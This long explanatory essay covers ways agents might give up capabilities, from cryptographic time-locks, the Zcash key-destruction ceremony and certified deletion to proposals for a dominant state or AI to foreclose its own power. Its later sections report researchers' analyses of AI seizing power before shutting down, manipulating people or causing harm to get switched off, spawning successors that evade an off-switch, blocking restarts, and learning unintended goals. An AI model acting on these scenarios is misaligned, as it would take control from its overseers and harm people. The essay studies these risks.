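The multiplication result is closer to what a solver does, because squaring is a kind of multiplication. On 6 October, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that multiplies two *n*-digit numbers in very slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps, which most experts had thought was the limit. The blog post *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes an assessment that the gain is asymptotic, appearing only as numbers become enormously large, and is not practical.

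Even the previous record did not help someone like Fabrot. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached *n* log *n* in 2019, but Communications of the ACM noted that their method beat others only for extremely large numbers. According to *Integer Multiplication in NlogN Time* (2019), GMP relies on an older algorithm for big multiplications, and the 616-digit numbers in LCS35 are small enough for even simpler methods. These algorithms also reduce the total number of steps, but a chip like Cryptophage's already does many steps of one squaring at once. If a new method made squaring 1% faster, a 35-year lock would open about four months early.

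The multiplication result is more worrying as a precedent. Experts believed in the *n* log *n* limit for decades without a proof, and it turned out to be wrong. Time-locks depend on two other unproved beliefs, that ordinary computers cannot factor large numbers quickly and that nobody can divide up a long series of squarings. Neither has been disproved in thirty years of human effort, but that is weaker evidence that they would withstand an AI system far better at mathematics than any human. A superintelligence that locked up some of its abilities this way would have to be sure that it could not find a shortcut with the abilities it kept.

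### What an agent can gain from a temporary lock

Some agents may prefer to give up a capability only temporarily. A company that discovered its model could design biological weapons might encrypt the weights and time-lock the key for five years instead of deleting the weights. A thief who copied the files the next day would also have to wait, unless they had much faster chips. The company's own safety researchers could not study the model during that time.

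A time-lock also delays the agent only until it can regain the capability some other way, so it works better when what is locked up is hard to replace. If the company could train an equivalent model in six months, a five-year lock on the weights would hold it back for six months at most.

A temporary lock could still end an agent's dominance for good, because dominance depends on what others can do. Suppose a state is two years ahead of its rivals in AI and locks itself out of its best systems for three years. If it can't rebuild them sooner and the rivals keep their pace, the rivals will have surpassed those systems by the time the lock opens, and the state will have lost its lead. The lock can't guarantee this, because if the rivals stop or fail, the state will be as dominant as before once it regains access.

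The agent could also recover its abilities in stages. Rivest and colleagues imagined a homeowner giving a bank a set of encrypted mortgage payments, one of which becomes usable each month. An agent could similarly lock each tool for a different period, so people could see how it used the first before the second became available. But if they disliked what they saw, they could not stop the second lock from opening unless they held part of the key.

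## Destroying secret keys: the Zcash ceremony

An agent can permanently give up an ability by destroying the secret key it requires. In October 2016, six people did this while setting up a new cryptocurrency, Zcash. Each person created one part of a secret number and then destroyed that part. Anyone who had obtained all six parts could have created unlimited coins, probably without other users ever noticing.

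### Why Zcash needed a secret

Bitcoin's public ledger lists every payment, so anyone can add up the coins and check that nobody has made extra ones. Zcash lets people hide the sender, the recipient and the amount. Each hidden payment comes with a zero-knowledge proof, a short string of data that lets other users' computers check that the payment follows the rules, including the rule against creating money, without learning anything else about it.

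In simplified form, the software turns the rules into a claim that two polynomials (expressions such as *x*² + 3*x*) are identical, which is true only if the payment is honest. It checks the claim at a single secret value of *x*, called *s*. One value is enough because different polynomials are equal at relatively few values of *x*. For example, *x*² and 3*x* − 2 are equal only when *x* is 1 or 2. Two different polynomials of degree two million are equal at no more than two million values, and *s* could be any of about 10<sup>76</sup>. A false claim would pass less than once in 10<sup>70</sup> tries.

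But a cheat who knows *s* can design a false claim that passes. If the check always happens at 2, for example, 3*x* − 2 can pass for *x*² because both equal 4 there. Zcash's public parameters, the fixed numbers that everyone uses to make and check proofs, therefore contain *s* only in a hidden form. They start from *g*, a point on an elliptic curve (a kind of curve whose points can be added together), and include *s*·*g*, the sum of *s* copies of *g*. A computer can calculate *s*·*g* from *s* almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover *s* from *s*·*g*.

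Someone has to hold *s* briefly to calculate the parameters. Zcash's developers called *s* "toxic waste". *The Design of the Ceremony*, by Electric Coin Company, the company behind Zcash, explains that a system that hides payment amounts may lose the ability to detect counterfeiting. The simplest procedure is for one trusted party to generate *s*, publish the parameters and destroy *s*. The security firm NCC Group points out that the chance to counterfeit a lot of money might be enough to make such a party dishonest.

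### Six people with hammers

Zcash instead split the work of creating the secret so that nobody ever had all of it. Fox-IT, another security firm, describes a version for two people. Alice picks a random number *s*<sub>1</sub>, calculates *A* = *s*<sub>1</sub>·*g* and sends only *A* to Bob. Bob picks *s*<sub>2</sub> and publishes *B* = *s*<sub>2</sub>·*A*. The combined secret is *s*<sub>1</sub> × *s*<sub>2</sub>, which neither of them knows.

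The same method works with powers and remainders. Alice raises 5 to the power of her secret number, 3, divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 10. Bob raises 10 to the power of his secret number, 4, divides by 23 and gets a remainder of 18. The combined secret is 3 × 4 = 12, since 5<sup>12</sup> divided by 23 also leaves a remainder of 18. If Alice destroys her number, Bob knows only that the secret is 4 times something. He could try every possibility in this example, but not if there were 10<sup>76</sup>. With six people, five could keep and pool their shares and still be unable to work out the secret if the sixth had destroyed hers.

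Bob could cheat by ignoring Alice's number and starting again from 5, and he would then know the whole secret. Real ceremonies prevent this by making each participant prove that they built on the previous person's result.

The six participants worked in different places, on computers they kept offline. According to CoinDesk's *Zcash and the Art of Security Theater*, their instructions specified the hardware and explained how to burn data onto a series of DVDs. Fortune (2017) reports that someone smashed the computer's circuitry at the end while Zcash's founder, Zooko Wilcox, and his companions celebrated with barbecue and whisky. Several participants used aliases, including Edward Snowden, who revealed his involvement in 2022.

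If each participant has a probability *q* of leaking or losing control of their share, independently of the others, the probability that all *n* shares escape is *q*<sup>*n*</sup>. Even if *q* is one half, this is only 1.6% for six people. But they all ran the same software. If there is a probability *c* that one fault or hidden back door exposed everyone at once, the total is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*<sup>*n*</sup>

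With *c* at 1%, six people give 2.5%, and any number of extra people can't bring it below 1%.

Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer who took part, made a similar complaint. He wrote an account of how he had destroyed his share, but later withdrew it because it was still unclear whether participants could confirm that the program they ran matched the published source code. He no longer thought the setup deserved to be called a multi-party computation, which made his involvement pointless. A critic at okTurtles (2016) had already accused the Zcash team of using jargon to play down the risk.

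### Counterfeiting without the secret

On 1 March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the Zcash company, found a way to counterfeit coins without the secret. The mistake was in the academic paper that described the proof system. OSV's *CVE-2019-7167* (2019), an entry in a database of software flaws, explains that the procedure for generating the parameters produced extra numbers. Anyone who had them could bypass one of the checks and turn a proof of one statement into an apparently valid proof of another. The ceremony had published these numbers in its transcript, so counterfeiting would have been possible even if all six participants had destroyed their shares.

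The company told almost nobody and took the transcript offline. It fixed the flaw on 28 October 2018 as part of an upgrade called Sapling, which introduced a different proof system. Electric Coin Company found no evidence that anyone else had discovered or used the flaw. When the company disclosed it in February 2019, Fortune (2019) reported that at least one smaller currency that had copied Zcash's code, Bitcoin Private, apparently still had the flaw. Bitcoin Private's coins had a total market value of $18 million.

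The new proof system needed a new secret, so Zcash organized a larger ceremony, called Powers of Tau, with nearly ninety participants. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, patrickmn describes taking part with Amber Baldet in New York. As in the first ceremony, one honest participant was enough to keep the secret from being recovered. From October 2018 the network no longer accepted proofs made with the 2016 parameters, so the original secret would have been useless even to someone who had kept all of it.

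In May 2022 Zcash opened Orchard, a separate pool of hidden coins. Crypto Valley Journal's *ZEC crash* (2026) notes that Orchard used Halo 2, a proof system without a trusted setup. Halo 2's parameters come from a public procedure that anyone can repeat, so nobody had to destroy a secret key.

Orchard also had a flaw that allowed counterfeiting. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026), in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, report that Taylor Hornby found it on 29 May 2026 with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the day before. One of the rules for a valid payment was too loose, so a multiplication could pass its check with false inputs. On a private test network, Hornby's program created unlimited fake coins that nobody could detect. Developers completed an emergency fix on 2 June, four years after the pool opened. Zcash's price fell from over $600 to under $350.

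Josh Swihart, who runs the team that coordinated the fix, told users that the mistake was in handwritten rules and that the underlying cryptography was sound, according to Bitcoinist's *Zcash Bug Could Have Minted Unlimited ZEC Undetected* (2026). That is true, but the mistake could still have let a counterfeiter create unlimited ZEC. Destroying the secret removed one way to do that but did not prevent any other.

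Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone used the flaw, because it had escaped expert reviewers for years. They admit that cryptography cannot settle whether anyone did, and they proposed moving everyone's coins to a new pool through a kind of turnstile. The network counts the coins that enter a pool and lets no more than that number leave. Suppose a pool's records show 400,000 coins and a forger adds 100,000 fakes. If the forger withdraws the fakes first, the turnstile still protects the total supply, but only 300,000 coins are left for the honest owners, and the slowest of them lose theirs. A user who commented on the proposal pointed out that a quick forger could withdraw first.

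It also reveals counterfeiting only if people try to withdraw. The Block's *Zcash's major network upgrade NU7 goes live on mainnet* (2026) reports that about 12,224 coins were still in Zcash's oldest pool when an upgrade permanently closed it on 5 November 2026. They were worth about $15 million at that week's price. Because the pool is closed, nobody will find out whether the owners could all have withdrawn their coins.

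### How permanent is it?

The parameters from a ceremony still determine the secret, just as a time-lock's public number determines its factors. The secret is protected only because no one has a fast way to compute it, which cryptographers call computational secrecy. This protection lasts until someone finds a better algorithm or builds a better machine, such as a quantum computer large enough to run Shor's algorithm.

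Zcash users are already planning for this. About 400,000 coins, 2% of the supply, are still in the Sapling pool. In *ZIPs and Trusted Setup Ceremonies*, Willems describes Sapling's trusted setup as a single point of failure for all of them. In April 2026, the Zcash forum post *Sapling withdraw-only discussion kickoff* argued for freezing all the vulnerable pools before quantum computers arrive. In late November, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and rumours about RSA, the development team Zakura urged the network to retire Sapling faster. The Block's *The time to prepare for a cryptographic breakthrough is before it happens* (2026) reports that Zakura considered a practical attack highly speculative.

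The team's estimates support that. According to CryptoPotato's *Zcash Developers Map Out Response to Possible Cryptographic Breakthrough*, Zakura calculated that breaking Sapling's curve would cost between $1 trillion and $300 trillion even if attacks became a billion times more efficient. BN-254, a smaller curve of the kind used for the 2016 parameters, would probably be broken much sooner. If that happens, someone will be able to work out the secret number that six people destroyed, but it will be useless. It only had to stay hidden for the two years in which the network accepted proofs based on the 2016 parameters.

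An agent that encrypts its most dangerous designs and destroys the key can't rely on a deadline like that. Anyone with a copy of the encrypted file can keep it and wait for better methods, which sometimes arrive suddenly. In July 2026 Anthropic described an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. An Anthropic researcher developed the attack with the model Mythos Preview. Halving the effective size of a 128-bit encryption key would cut the time needed to search for it, at a billion billion guesses a second, from eleven trillion years to 18 seconds.

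One kind of encryption, the one-time pad, withstands unlimited computing power. Its key is a string of random letters as long as the message, used only once. Each key letter sets how far to shift the matching letter of the message, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z. Suppose the encrypted message is QXM. The key STU decrypts it to YES, and the key DXO decrypts it to NAY. Every other three-letter message also has exactly one key that fits, and all the keys are equally likely. If the key is gone, even a superintelligence that tried every possible key would end up with a list of every three-letter message and could only guess which one was sent. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, proved in the 1940s that this secrecy holds no matter how much computing power an attacker has.

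A one-time pad's key must be as long as the data it encrypts, so destroying the random key for a terabyte of designs is no quicker than erasing the designs themselves. A pad can still divide control between two parties. If one holds the encrypted file and the other holds the pad, either can destroy the designs for good by erasing what it holds, provided nobody kept another copy.

A one-time pad would not have worked for Zcash, because the parameters had to let strangers check proofs that depended on *s* and so had to contain information about *s*. A pad can hide a file completely because nobody uses the encrypted version. An agent that wants the public to keep using something that depends on a destroyed secret usually has to accept computational secrecy.

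### Keys that somebody could guess

All this assumes that the key was random. If a program generates a key from the time to the nearest second, an attacker who knows the decade has only about 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> keys to try, even if the key is long.

| How the key was made | Possibilities | Time at a million guesses a second | Time at 10<sup>18</sup> guesses a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time within a known decade | 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 5 minutes | Less than a billionth of a second |
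| 64 random bits | 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 600,000 years | 18 seconds |
| 128 random bits | 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> years | 10<sup>13</sup> years |
| 256 random bits | 10<sup>77</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>63</sup> years | 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> years |

A case from 2026 involves public numbers whose origin was unknown. In 2000 the US government adopted several elliptic curves for digital signatures, and they now protect much of the internet. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied a 160-bit number, called a seed, for each curve without saying where the seeds came from. Some people suspected that the agency had picked them to create curves with a hidden weakness. Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician responsible, recalled making them from a joke phrase but could not produce it, and he died in 2023. That year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for finding the seeds'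 source. His *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* presented the search as a password-cracking challenge, assuming that the seeds were scrambled English sentences.

Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) that an internal model had found the real source of the seeds in under half an hour. They came from lrand48, an ordinary random number generator that the NSA's program had started from the clock. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes how Claude guessed that the program had used a standard 1990s generator and wrote a scanner to look for traces of 34 possible arrangements. In several seeds, the first bit of every 32-bit block was zero, a peculiarity of lrand48. Claude then worked out the generator's internal state and ran it backwards to its starting point.

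The ten starting points found were all clock times between May 1997 and April 1998. *P-256 und die NSA* (news.at) reports that the seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd candidate from a run started on 16 August 1997. Each starting time reproduces all 160 bits of its seed, which rules out coincidence. Valsorda reproduced the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026). According to Enter.co's *Curvas ECDSA*, one seed remains unexplained, and nobody knows why the program skipped some usable curves.

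The discovery broke no encryption, and it makes a back door less likely. But it also means that a destroyed key might be recoverable if it was generated from too few possible starting values. A 160-bit number has about 10<sup>48</sup> possible values, but lrand48 starts from a 32-bit number, which has only about four billion. If the NSA had used this method to make a secret key and then burned every copy, someone who could test guesses could have recovered it 29 years later. The recollections of the people who made it would have been misleading, but a systematic search could still have succeeded.

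Programmers still generate private keys from poor sources of randomness. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-110HTZ5M · jsrsasign* describes a software library that used the time and JavaScript's basic random function, which is predictable. By contrast, two participants in the Powers of Tau ceremony went up in a small aeroplane and generated their random numbers from radioactive Chernobyl debris.

### Proving that a secret is gone

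Smashing a computer that held a share of the key doesn't prove that the share is gone. It might also be on a memory stick, or an attacker might have read it through the wall beforehand. Derek Hinch, a security consultant who took part in the 2016 ceremony, attacked the memory of a similar computer to see whether anyone could have stolen his share, with little success. He said he was certain that the shares were generated and disposed of properly "on our end" (cryptonewz, 2017), but he could not vouch for the other five participants.

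Proving that information has been destroyed is hard because copying it leaves no trace on the original that would reveal a hidden copy. In their guidance for the US government, Chandramouli and Hibbard tell organizations to check that an erasure has worked and to record who did it, when and by what method. That record is useful to an auditor who trusts the organization, but to a rival state or a worried public it is only the organization's own signed statement.

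A verifier who doesn't trust the owner can sometimes confirm that a key is gone. In 2010 the computer scientists Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described a test for small devices. The verifier fills the device's entire memory with random data, then checks that the device has stored all of it. If the device has room for exactly one megabyte and can reproduce a megabyte of fresh random data, it can't also contain the old key. But the verifier has to know the true size of the memory and be sure that the device didn't send the key elsewhere first. Nobody can be sure of either with an AI system that runs in data centres around the world.

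Quantum physics offers a stronger guarantee because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam used this in *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2020). Roughly, the sender encodes an encrypted message in a series of photons (particles of light). Some photons carry the message, encoded as vertical or horizontal polarization. Others are traps, polarized along one of the two diagonals, and the recipient can't tell which photons are traps. To delete the message, the recipient measures every photon diagonally and reports the results. This gives the right answer for each trap but irreversibly scrambles the photons that carry the message.

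The sender then checks the traps. A recipient who kept the message by measuring every photon the other way would have to guess each trap's diagonal. With 40 traps, the chance of guessing them all is about one in a trillion. Broadbent and Islam proved that after a valid deletion, the recipient can't read the message even if they later get the key and have unlimited computing power.

This method works only for information that the recipient stored in quantum form and had not yet read. An AI system could use it to prove that it had given up a sealed file from someone else, but not that it had forgotten its own designs, which it already has in ordinary form and could have copied any number of times. The sender can also keep the original message. Quantum states are also hard to store for long, though engineers may solve that problem.

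### Losses that users can agree to reverse

Users of a cryptocurrency choose to run its rules, so they can agree to change what those rules have made final. In 2016 users of Ethereum, another cryptocurrency network, put about 14% of all its coins, called ether, into the DAO, an investment fund that was a program without managers. On 17 June an attacker exploited a mistake in the program to take 3.6 million ether, worth about $50 million. No key could open the account that now held the money, and the program's rules stopped the attacker from withdrawing it for several weeks. Meanwhile, developers wrote an update that moved the ether to an account from which investors could reclaim it. Most users adopted the update on 20 July. A minority refused on principle and kept running the old rules, under which the attacker kept the money. Their network still exists as Ethereum Classic.

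On 6 November 2017 an Ethereum user destroyed, apparently by accident, a piece of code that 587 digital wallets shared. The wallets, made by a company called Parity, held about 514,000 ether, then worth some $150 million. The owners still had their keys, but the keys did not work without the code.

A fix proposed in April 2018 would have put working code back at the same address without taking anything from anyone else. Supporters saw no reason to leave innocent people's money out of reach. Opponents replied that if the network rescued people whenever enough money was at stake, nobody could trust its rules to be final, and some objected that Parity would benefit from having its own mistake repaired. In a vote weighted by holdings, 55% were against and 39% in favour, and the network never adopted the proposal.

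Ethereum's users had as much power to undo the second loss as the first. They probably had less reason to do so, since the wallets held only about half a percent of all ether, there was no thief to stop before a deadline, and the DAO rescue had already split the network once. Zcash's users have the same kind of power over their own rules. The six participants destroyed the 2016 secret, which prevented anyone from using it to create coins undetected, but the users could still agree to issue more coins openly.

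## Proposals for a dominant state or AI that removes its own power

Someone who destroys a share of a cryptographic key gives up one narrow power. A state or an AI system that could overpower everyone else would have far more to give up, and others would have more reason to doubt that it had given up its power. Nobody has tried this, so the evidence consists of mathematical models and arguments.

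### Why a promise may not reassure rivals

In Patell and Guest's scenario, the United States is about to build AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, well before any other country. Rivals might risk even nuclear war to stop the United States if they thought it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way by every kind of power and keep that position indefinitely. It is far from clear that AI could give any country such an advantage, but the fear of it could cause a war anyway.

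The United States could promise not to threaten any country's survival. Patell and Guest use a simple game to work out when a rival should believe this. State A is building the AI, and State B must decide whether to attack first. A war costs each side *c*. If B waits, A becomes dominant. An aggressive A would gain *V* by exploiting its dominance, and B would lose *L*, which is more than *c*. Before B decides, A ties its own hands by arranging to pay a penalty *m* if it ever exploits its dominance. Exploiting it then brings an aggressive A *V* − *m*, while holding back brings it nothing, so the promise is credible only if

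*V* ≤ *m*

The usual penalty for breaking a promise is a damaged reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments punish a state by refusing to cooperate with it later, and a dominant state may no longer need their cooperation. The penalty is likely to shrink as the gain from breaking the promise grows. Some penalty would remain, since a country that could prosper peacefully might prefer that to ruling the world as a tyrant, but Patell and Guest doubt that this alone would hold a state to its promise.

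An upfront payment works even less well. If A pays *m* immediately and never gets it back, it still gains *V* by exploiting its position once it is dominant, so the payment doesn't change its choice. B also can't learn A's aims from the payment, because an aggressive A will match any payment that a peaceful A is willing to make. If *c* is 10 and *V* is 100 (invented numbers), a peaceful A would pay up to 10 to avoid a war, while an aggressive A would pay up to 110, because it would avoid the war and then gain *V* by dominating its rival.

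A's aims may also change, because new leaders take office and existing ones can be corrupted by power. Let *p* be the chance that a peaceful A has become aggressive by the time it is dominant. If the penalty would not deter it then, B expects to lose *pL* by waiting, so it waits only if

*p* ≤ *c*/*L*

If domination would be ten times as bad for B as a war, B attacks when it thinks the chance of domination is more than 10%. If domination would be a hundred times as bad, the threshold is 1%. A large enough penalty would deter even the most aggressive leaders, whatever their aims, but nobody knows how to create one that large.

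Real rivals would be less certain than State B, which makes reassurance easier. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that AI can produce a decisive advantage, a 40% chance that the United States would then get it and a 30% chance that it would use it to dominate others. The combined chance of domination is 6%, so a rival that regards domination as ten times as bad as war would wait. Patell and Guest suggest modest measures that might keep it from changing its mind, such as giving Congress more say over first strikes and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave. A later government could reverse these measures, but they may only have to last until the rivals catch up.

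### Removing the option

A foreclosure guarantee would avoid the comparison between *V* and *m*, because if the United States could not dominate its rivals, it would not matter how much it stood to gain from doing so. Removing an ability from an AI model is hard, since further training can often restore it. Patell and Guest identify three more difficulties.

One difficulty is convincing a rival that none of the powerful AI systems it knows about has the dangerous abilities, and that there are no others. To check the known systems, the rival's inspectors might need to see secrets that would help it build better AI. To rule out unknown ones, they might have to track large amounts of computing hardware across the United States in case some of it was in a secret data centre.

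Another problem is that people can use an AI's discoveries without the AI. A system that cannot design weapons may still do research that leads to them. A complete guarantee would have to cover these discoveries too, which could stop AI from helping with a great deal of useful science.

The third is succession. AI systems already help develop the next generation, so a system that cannot threaten anyone might help build one that can. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to work on a successor unless the successor included the same guarantee, including the rule about successors. This would have to work every time. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing the guarantee on intact, the guarantee would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations and a 36% chance of surviving twenty. The rule also would not stop engineers from building a new system without the old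 one's help.

Engineers might be able to build some of these limits into the chips that run AI. Researchers have proposed hardware that would block systems with certain abilities from running, but it may take several years to develop. It would also not solve the problem of inventions.

### Chips abroad and automatic penalties

If a state can't remove the option of dominating others, it could arrange to lose something valuable if it took that option. One way is escrow, in which an independent third party holds property until certain conditions are met. A deposit returned on a fixed date would achieve little, because the United States could wait to recover it and then attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest that the United States deposit AI chips, which it could leave abroad indefinitely and still use. It would house a large number of them in a country over which it had little control and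 run its AI on them remotely. If it broke its commitment, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

The right size for the deposit is hard to determine, because a sum that is enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Chips lack this advantage, since a country with powerful AI could presumably make more of them at home.

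A dominant United States might also take its chips back from their host by force. The host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack on anyone, so the United States would have to strike the host at the same time as the intended victim. That is harder than striking the victim alone, though a state with a decisive advantage might still manage it.

Automatic degradation does not need a host. In Patell and Guest's simplest example, a switch cuts the power to important military data centres if it detects an American first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return automatically if a participant reported a serious breach, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

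The switch needs evidence that nobody can fake. The United States might try to hide a strike from it, and a rival might try to make it detect one that never happened. The United States could also train new AI systems without the switch. Patell and Guest suggest that building such a system could itself trigger the penalty, but inspectors would then have to detect the work, which could be hidden in secret data centres.

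Under both schemes, the state keeps its full power until someone triggers the penalty, so the schemes work only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to anything like this today, and far from obvious that it should.

### Successors to an AI that switches itself off

An AI that disabled itself to leave people free would not need to convince a rival, but it would still face the succession problem. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that installing an off button and motivating an AI to let people press it is the easy part of making the AI safe to switch off. Switching it off achieves little if it has created other agents to carry on its task. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to create helpers that share it, and an AI motivated to shut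 itself down may not be motivated to shut down its helpers.

Forbidding successors is difficult because nobody can define them precisely. A separate AI program clearly counts, but a company, an employee or an idea that spreads among people might also carry on an AI's work. Limiting the AI's own power, such as the computing it uses, doesn't solve the problem either, because its measured power can fall to zero while a successor does everything the AI used to do.

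Armstrong sees more promise in limiting the AI's total influence on the world, which would cover successors without anyone having to identify them. He thinks the best version may be giving the AI the goal of leaving no detectable trace, since a surviving successor would be a trace. But a definition of influence may have gaps, and any remaining successors could then cause trouble. The goal of leaving no trace would also be too strict for a benevolent superintelligence, because a cure it had given people would count as a trace.

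LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a case in which an AI might choose to destroy itself in favour of a more powerful one with the same goals. Doing so would eliminate the first AI's own capabilities but increase the power serving its goals.

A benevolent agent might build a successor for good reasons, without meaning to cheat. It might leave a system to run the hospitals, or a guardian to stop anyone from rebuilding the agent. A guardian that could prevent every laboratory in the world from building a superintelligence would have much of the power the agent had meant to give up.

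### AI whose goal is to be off

Some researchers have proposed building AI that wants to be shut down, as a safeguard against AI that turns out to be more capable than its makers expected. They say an AI wants something if it acts to bring it about, whether or not it has feelings. A benevolent AI that steps aside would have different motives, but it would also have to be willing to shut down.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied an idealized agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward. It dies if no further observation arrives, so

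chance of death = 1 − sum of the probabilities of all possible next observations

An agent collects no rewards after it dies, so death is worth exactly zero to it. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.6 at each of its next ten steps. Staying alive is worth 6, so it avoids death. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes staying alive worth −4, while death is still worth 0, so the agent will now take any action that is certain to kill it at once. Subtracting the same number from every reward normally doesn't change what such an agent does, but here it does because the value of death stays at zero.

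Martin and colleagues suggest that an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself until it was superintelligent. They admit that a suicidal agent is dangerous, and that giving it a fairly safe way to die is a significant design problem. Their idealized agent cannot be built, because no computer could carry out its calculations, and real systems may behave differently.

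The philosophers Goldstein and Robinson, in *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would control access to the off switch and let the AI use it after it had done useful work. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers a similar plan, in which the AI's primary goal is to be off and its secondary goal is to be helpful. He warns against relying on it without other safety methods.

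One attraction of making shutdown an AI's goal is that it is easier to define than a goal like human flourishing. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that designers could define it as keeping the AI's computing use below a certain level. But this definition would not count the computing that a successor used. A commenter on an online draft of their paper also asked what it would mean for a system made of many running copies to switch "itself" off. It might have to stop one copy, stop all of them or erase every stored copy of its weights. The commenter added that the system might train new models and these might not have the same goal.

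Goldstein and Robinson respond to the worry about successors by arguing that an AI would face the same problem as its human makers, since any agent it built might have the wrong goals. It would therefore want to build safe agents, probably with a shutdown goal of their own. This is plausible if a badly behaved successor might prevent the AI from shutting down. But an AI that cared only about being shut down would have no reason to prevent trouble that a successor would cause only after the shutdown.

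### Acting on the world before shutting down

An AI that wants to make a thousand paper clips can never be completely sure it has succeeded, so it may use more and more resources to check. Goldstein and Robinson point out that an AI that has shut down can't do this. An AI that wants to shut down would have to take any drastic action before it tries. It might worry, for example, that people would respond to a failed attempt by making sure it could never try again, which would give it a reason to take power away from them first.

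An AI that cares only about shutting down might try to take power first, to make sure that it succeeds. One reply is that people might stop an AI that tried to take power, so it would do better simply to try to shut down. If a simple attempt has a 95% chance of working, and an AI that tries to take power first has only a 50% chance of ever shutting down, it should make the simple attempt. But if the AI is so far ahead of everyone else that taking power first would raise its chance to 99%, it should take power. The reply therefore works for an AI that people can still stop, but not for a dominant one.

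The motive is stronger if the AI's goal is to stay off. Conitzer asks whether people would respond to a system shutting itself down by turning it back on and making shutdown a little harder. Martin and colleagues avoid this problem by defining death as final. But suppose an agent receives a penalty of 0.4 for each step it stays on, and people will restart it for another 1,000 steps if it shuts down now. If it shuts down immediately, its total penalty will be 400. If it could first spend 100 steps making sure that nobody could ever restart it, the total would be only 40.

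Conitzer worries that an AI might make major changes to the world to create ideal conditions for its shutdown, or build other powerful systems to ensure that the shutdown had succeeded. He would therefore tell the AI to shut down quickly, without affecting much else. This would help if designers could specify it precisely, but doing so is hard. He adds that an AI might delay its own shutdown to help similar AIs achieve theirs, reasoning that they would probably do the same for it.

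An AI that did not mind being restarted would have less reason to interfere, but Goldstein and Robinson warn that if it expected to wake up and had other goals to pursue, it might set up defences to stop people from disabling it permanently while it was off. Training might also go slightly wrong and produce an AI that wants to shut down as many times as possible, and so needs someone or something to keep turning it back on.

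The AI might also manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson do not think this is a decisive objection, because the only result would be that the AI was off. Commenters on their draft disagreed, arguing that if the AI found it hard to persuade people to switch it off, it might find it easier to do real harm so that they would have to stop it.

A benevolent superintelligence would presumably care about the people it left behind, which should rule out harming them to bring about its own shutdown. But people who were free to build what they liked might rebuild it, so to be sure of staying off, it would have to control what they built.

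### Whether a weakened AI would want its power back

An AI might also give up most of its abilities and keep running. It could then regain them if it wanted to and still had enough ability to learn.

In a 2008 talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the standard argument that almost any goal gives a powerful AI a reason to improve itself and acquire resources. A chess-playing robot that finds a better way to learn will play better chess for the rest of its existence. If its designers block access to its code, it will look for a way around the barrier. Even an AI with a built-in revulsion to changing itself might build other agents to do the forbidden computations.

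This suggests that a weakened AI would try to recover if it still had any ambitious goal. An AI that gave up its knowledge of biology but still wanted to cure cancer would soon want that knowledge back. But Omohundro also argued that AI systems will normally protect their goals from change, since a system with different goals would no longer pursue its current ones. An AI whose goals include staying weak would have the same reason to protect them. The LessWrong Wiki lists an AI that aims to be as unintelligent as possible among the exceptions to the usual drive for power.

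An AI that wants to stay weak has to be careful about what it deletes. If it erases the values or memories that led it to give up its power, the remaining system may see that it lacks useful abilities without knowing why it gave them up. It also has to settle in advance any conflict between staying weak and its other goals. Otherwise, an AI that also wanted to help people might decide after an epidemic that helping was more important.

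The law professor Peter Salib questions whether even an ambitious AI would want to become more capable. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that a stronger AI threatens the weaker AI that builds it in the same way that it threatens people. The weaker AI has to align the stronger one, meaning give it the intended goals, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

An AI may not be able to simply copy its own goal into the new system, because the goal an AI learns may differ from the one its designers rewarded. In an experiment that Salib cites, researchers trained an AI to collect keys and open chests but rewarded it only for opening chests. During training there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. It had apparently learned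 to value the keys themselves.

An AI that trains its successor could fail to pass on its own goals, just as its designers failed to pass on theirs. Suppose designers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal. It then trains a more capable AI with the same rewards, and that one learns to value casting metal in moulds. The successor makes more paper clips, but it competes with the first AI for metal. The same conflict would arise if the first AI retrained itself instead of training a separate successor.

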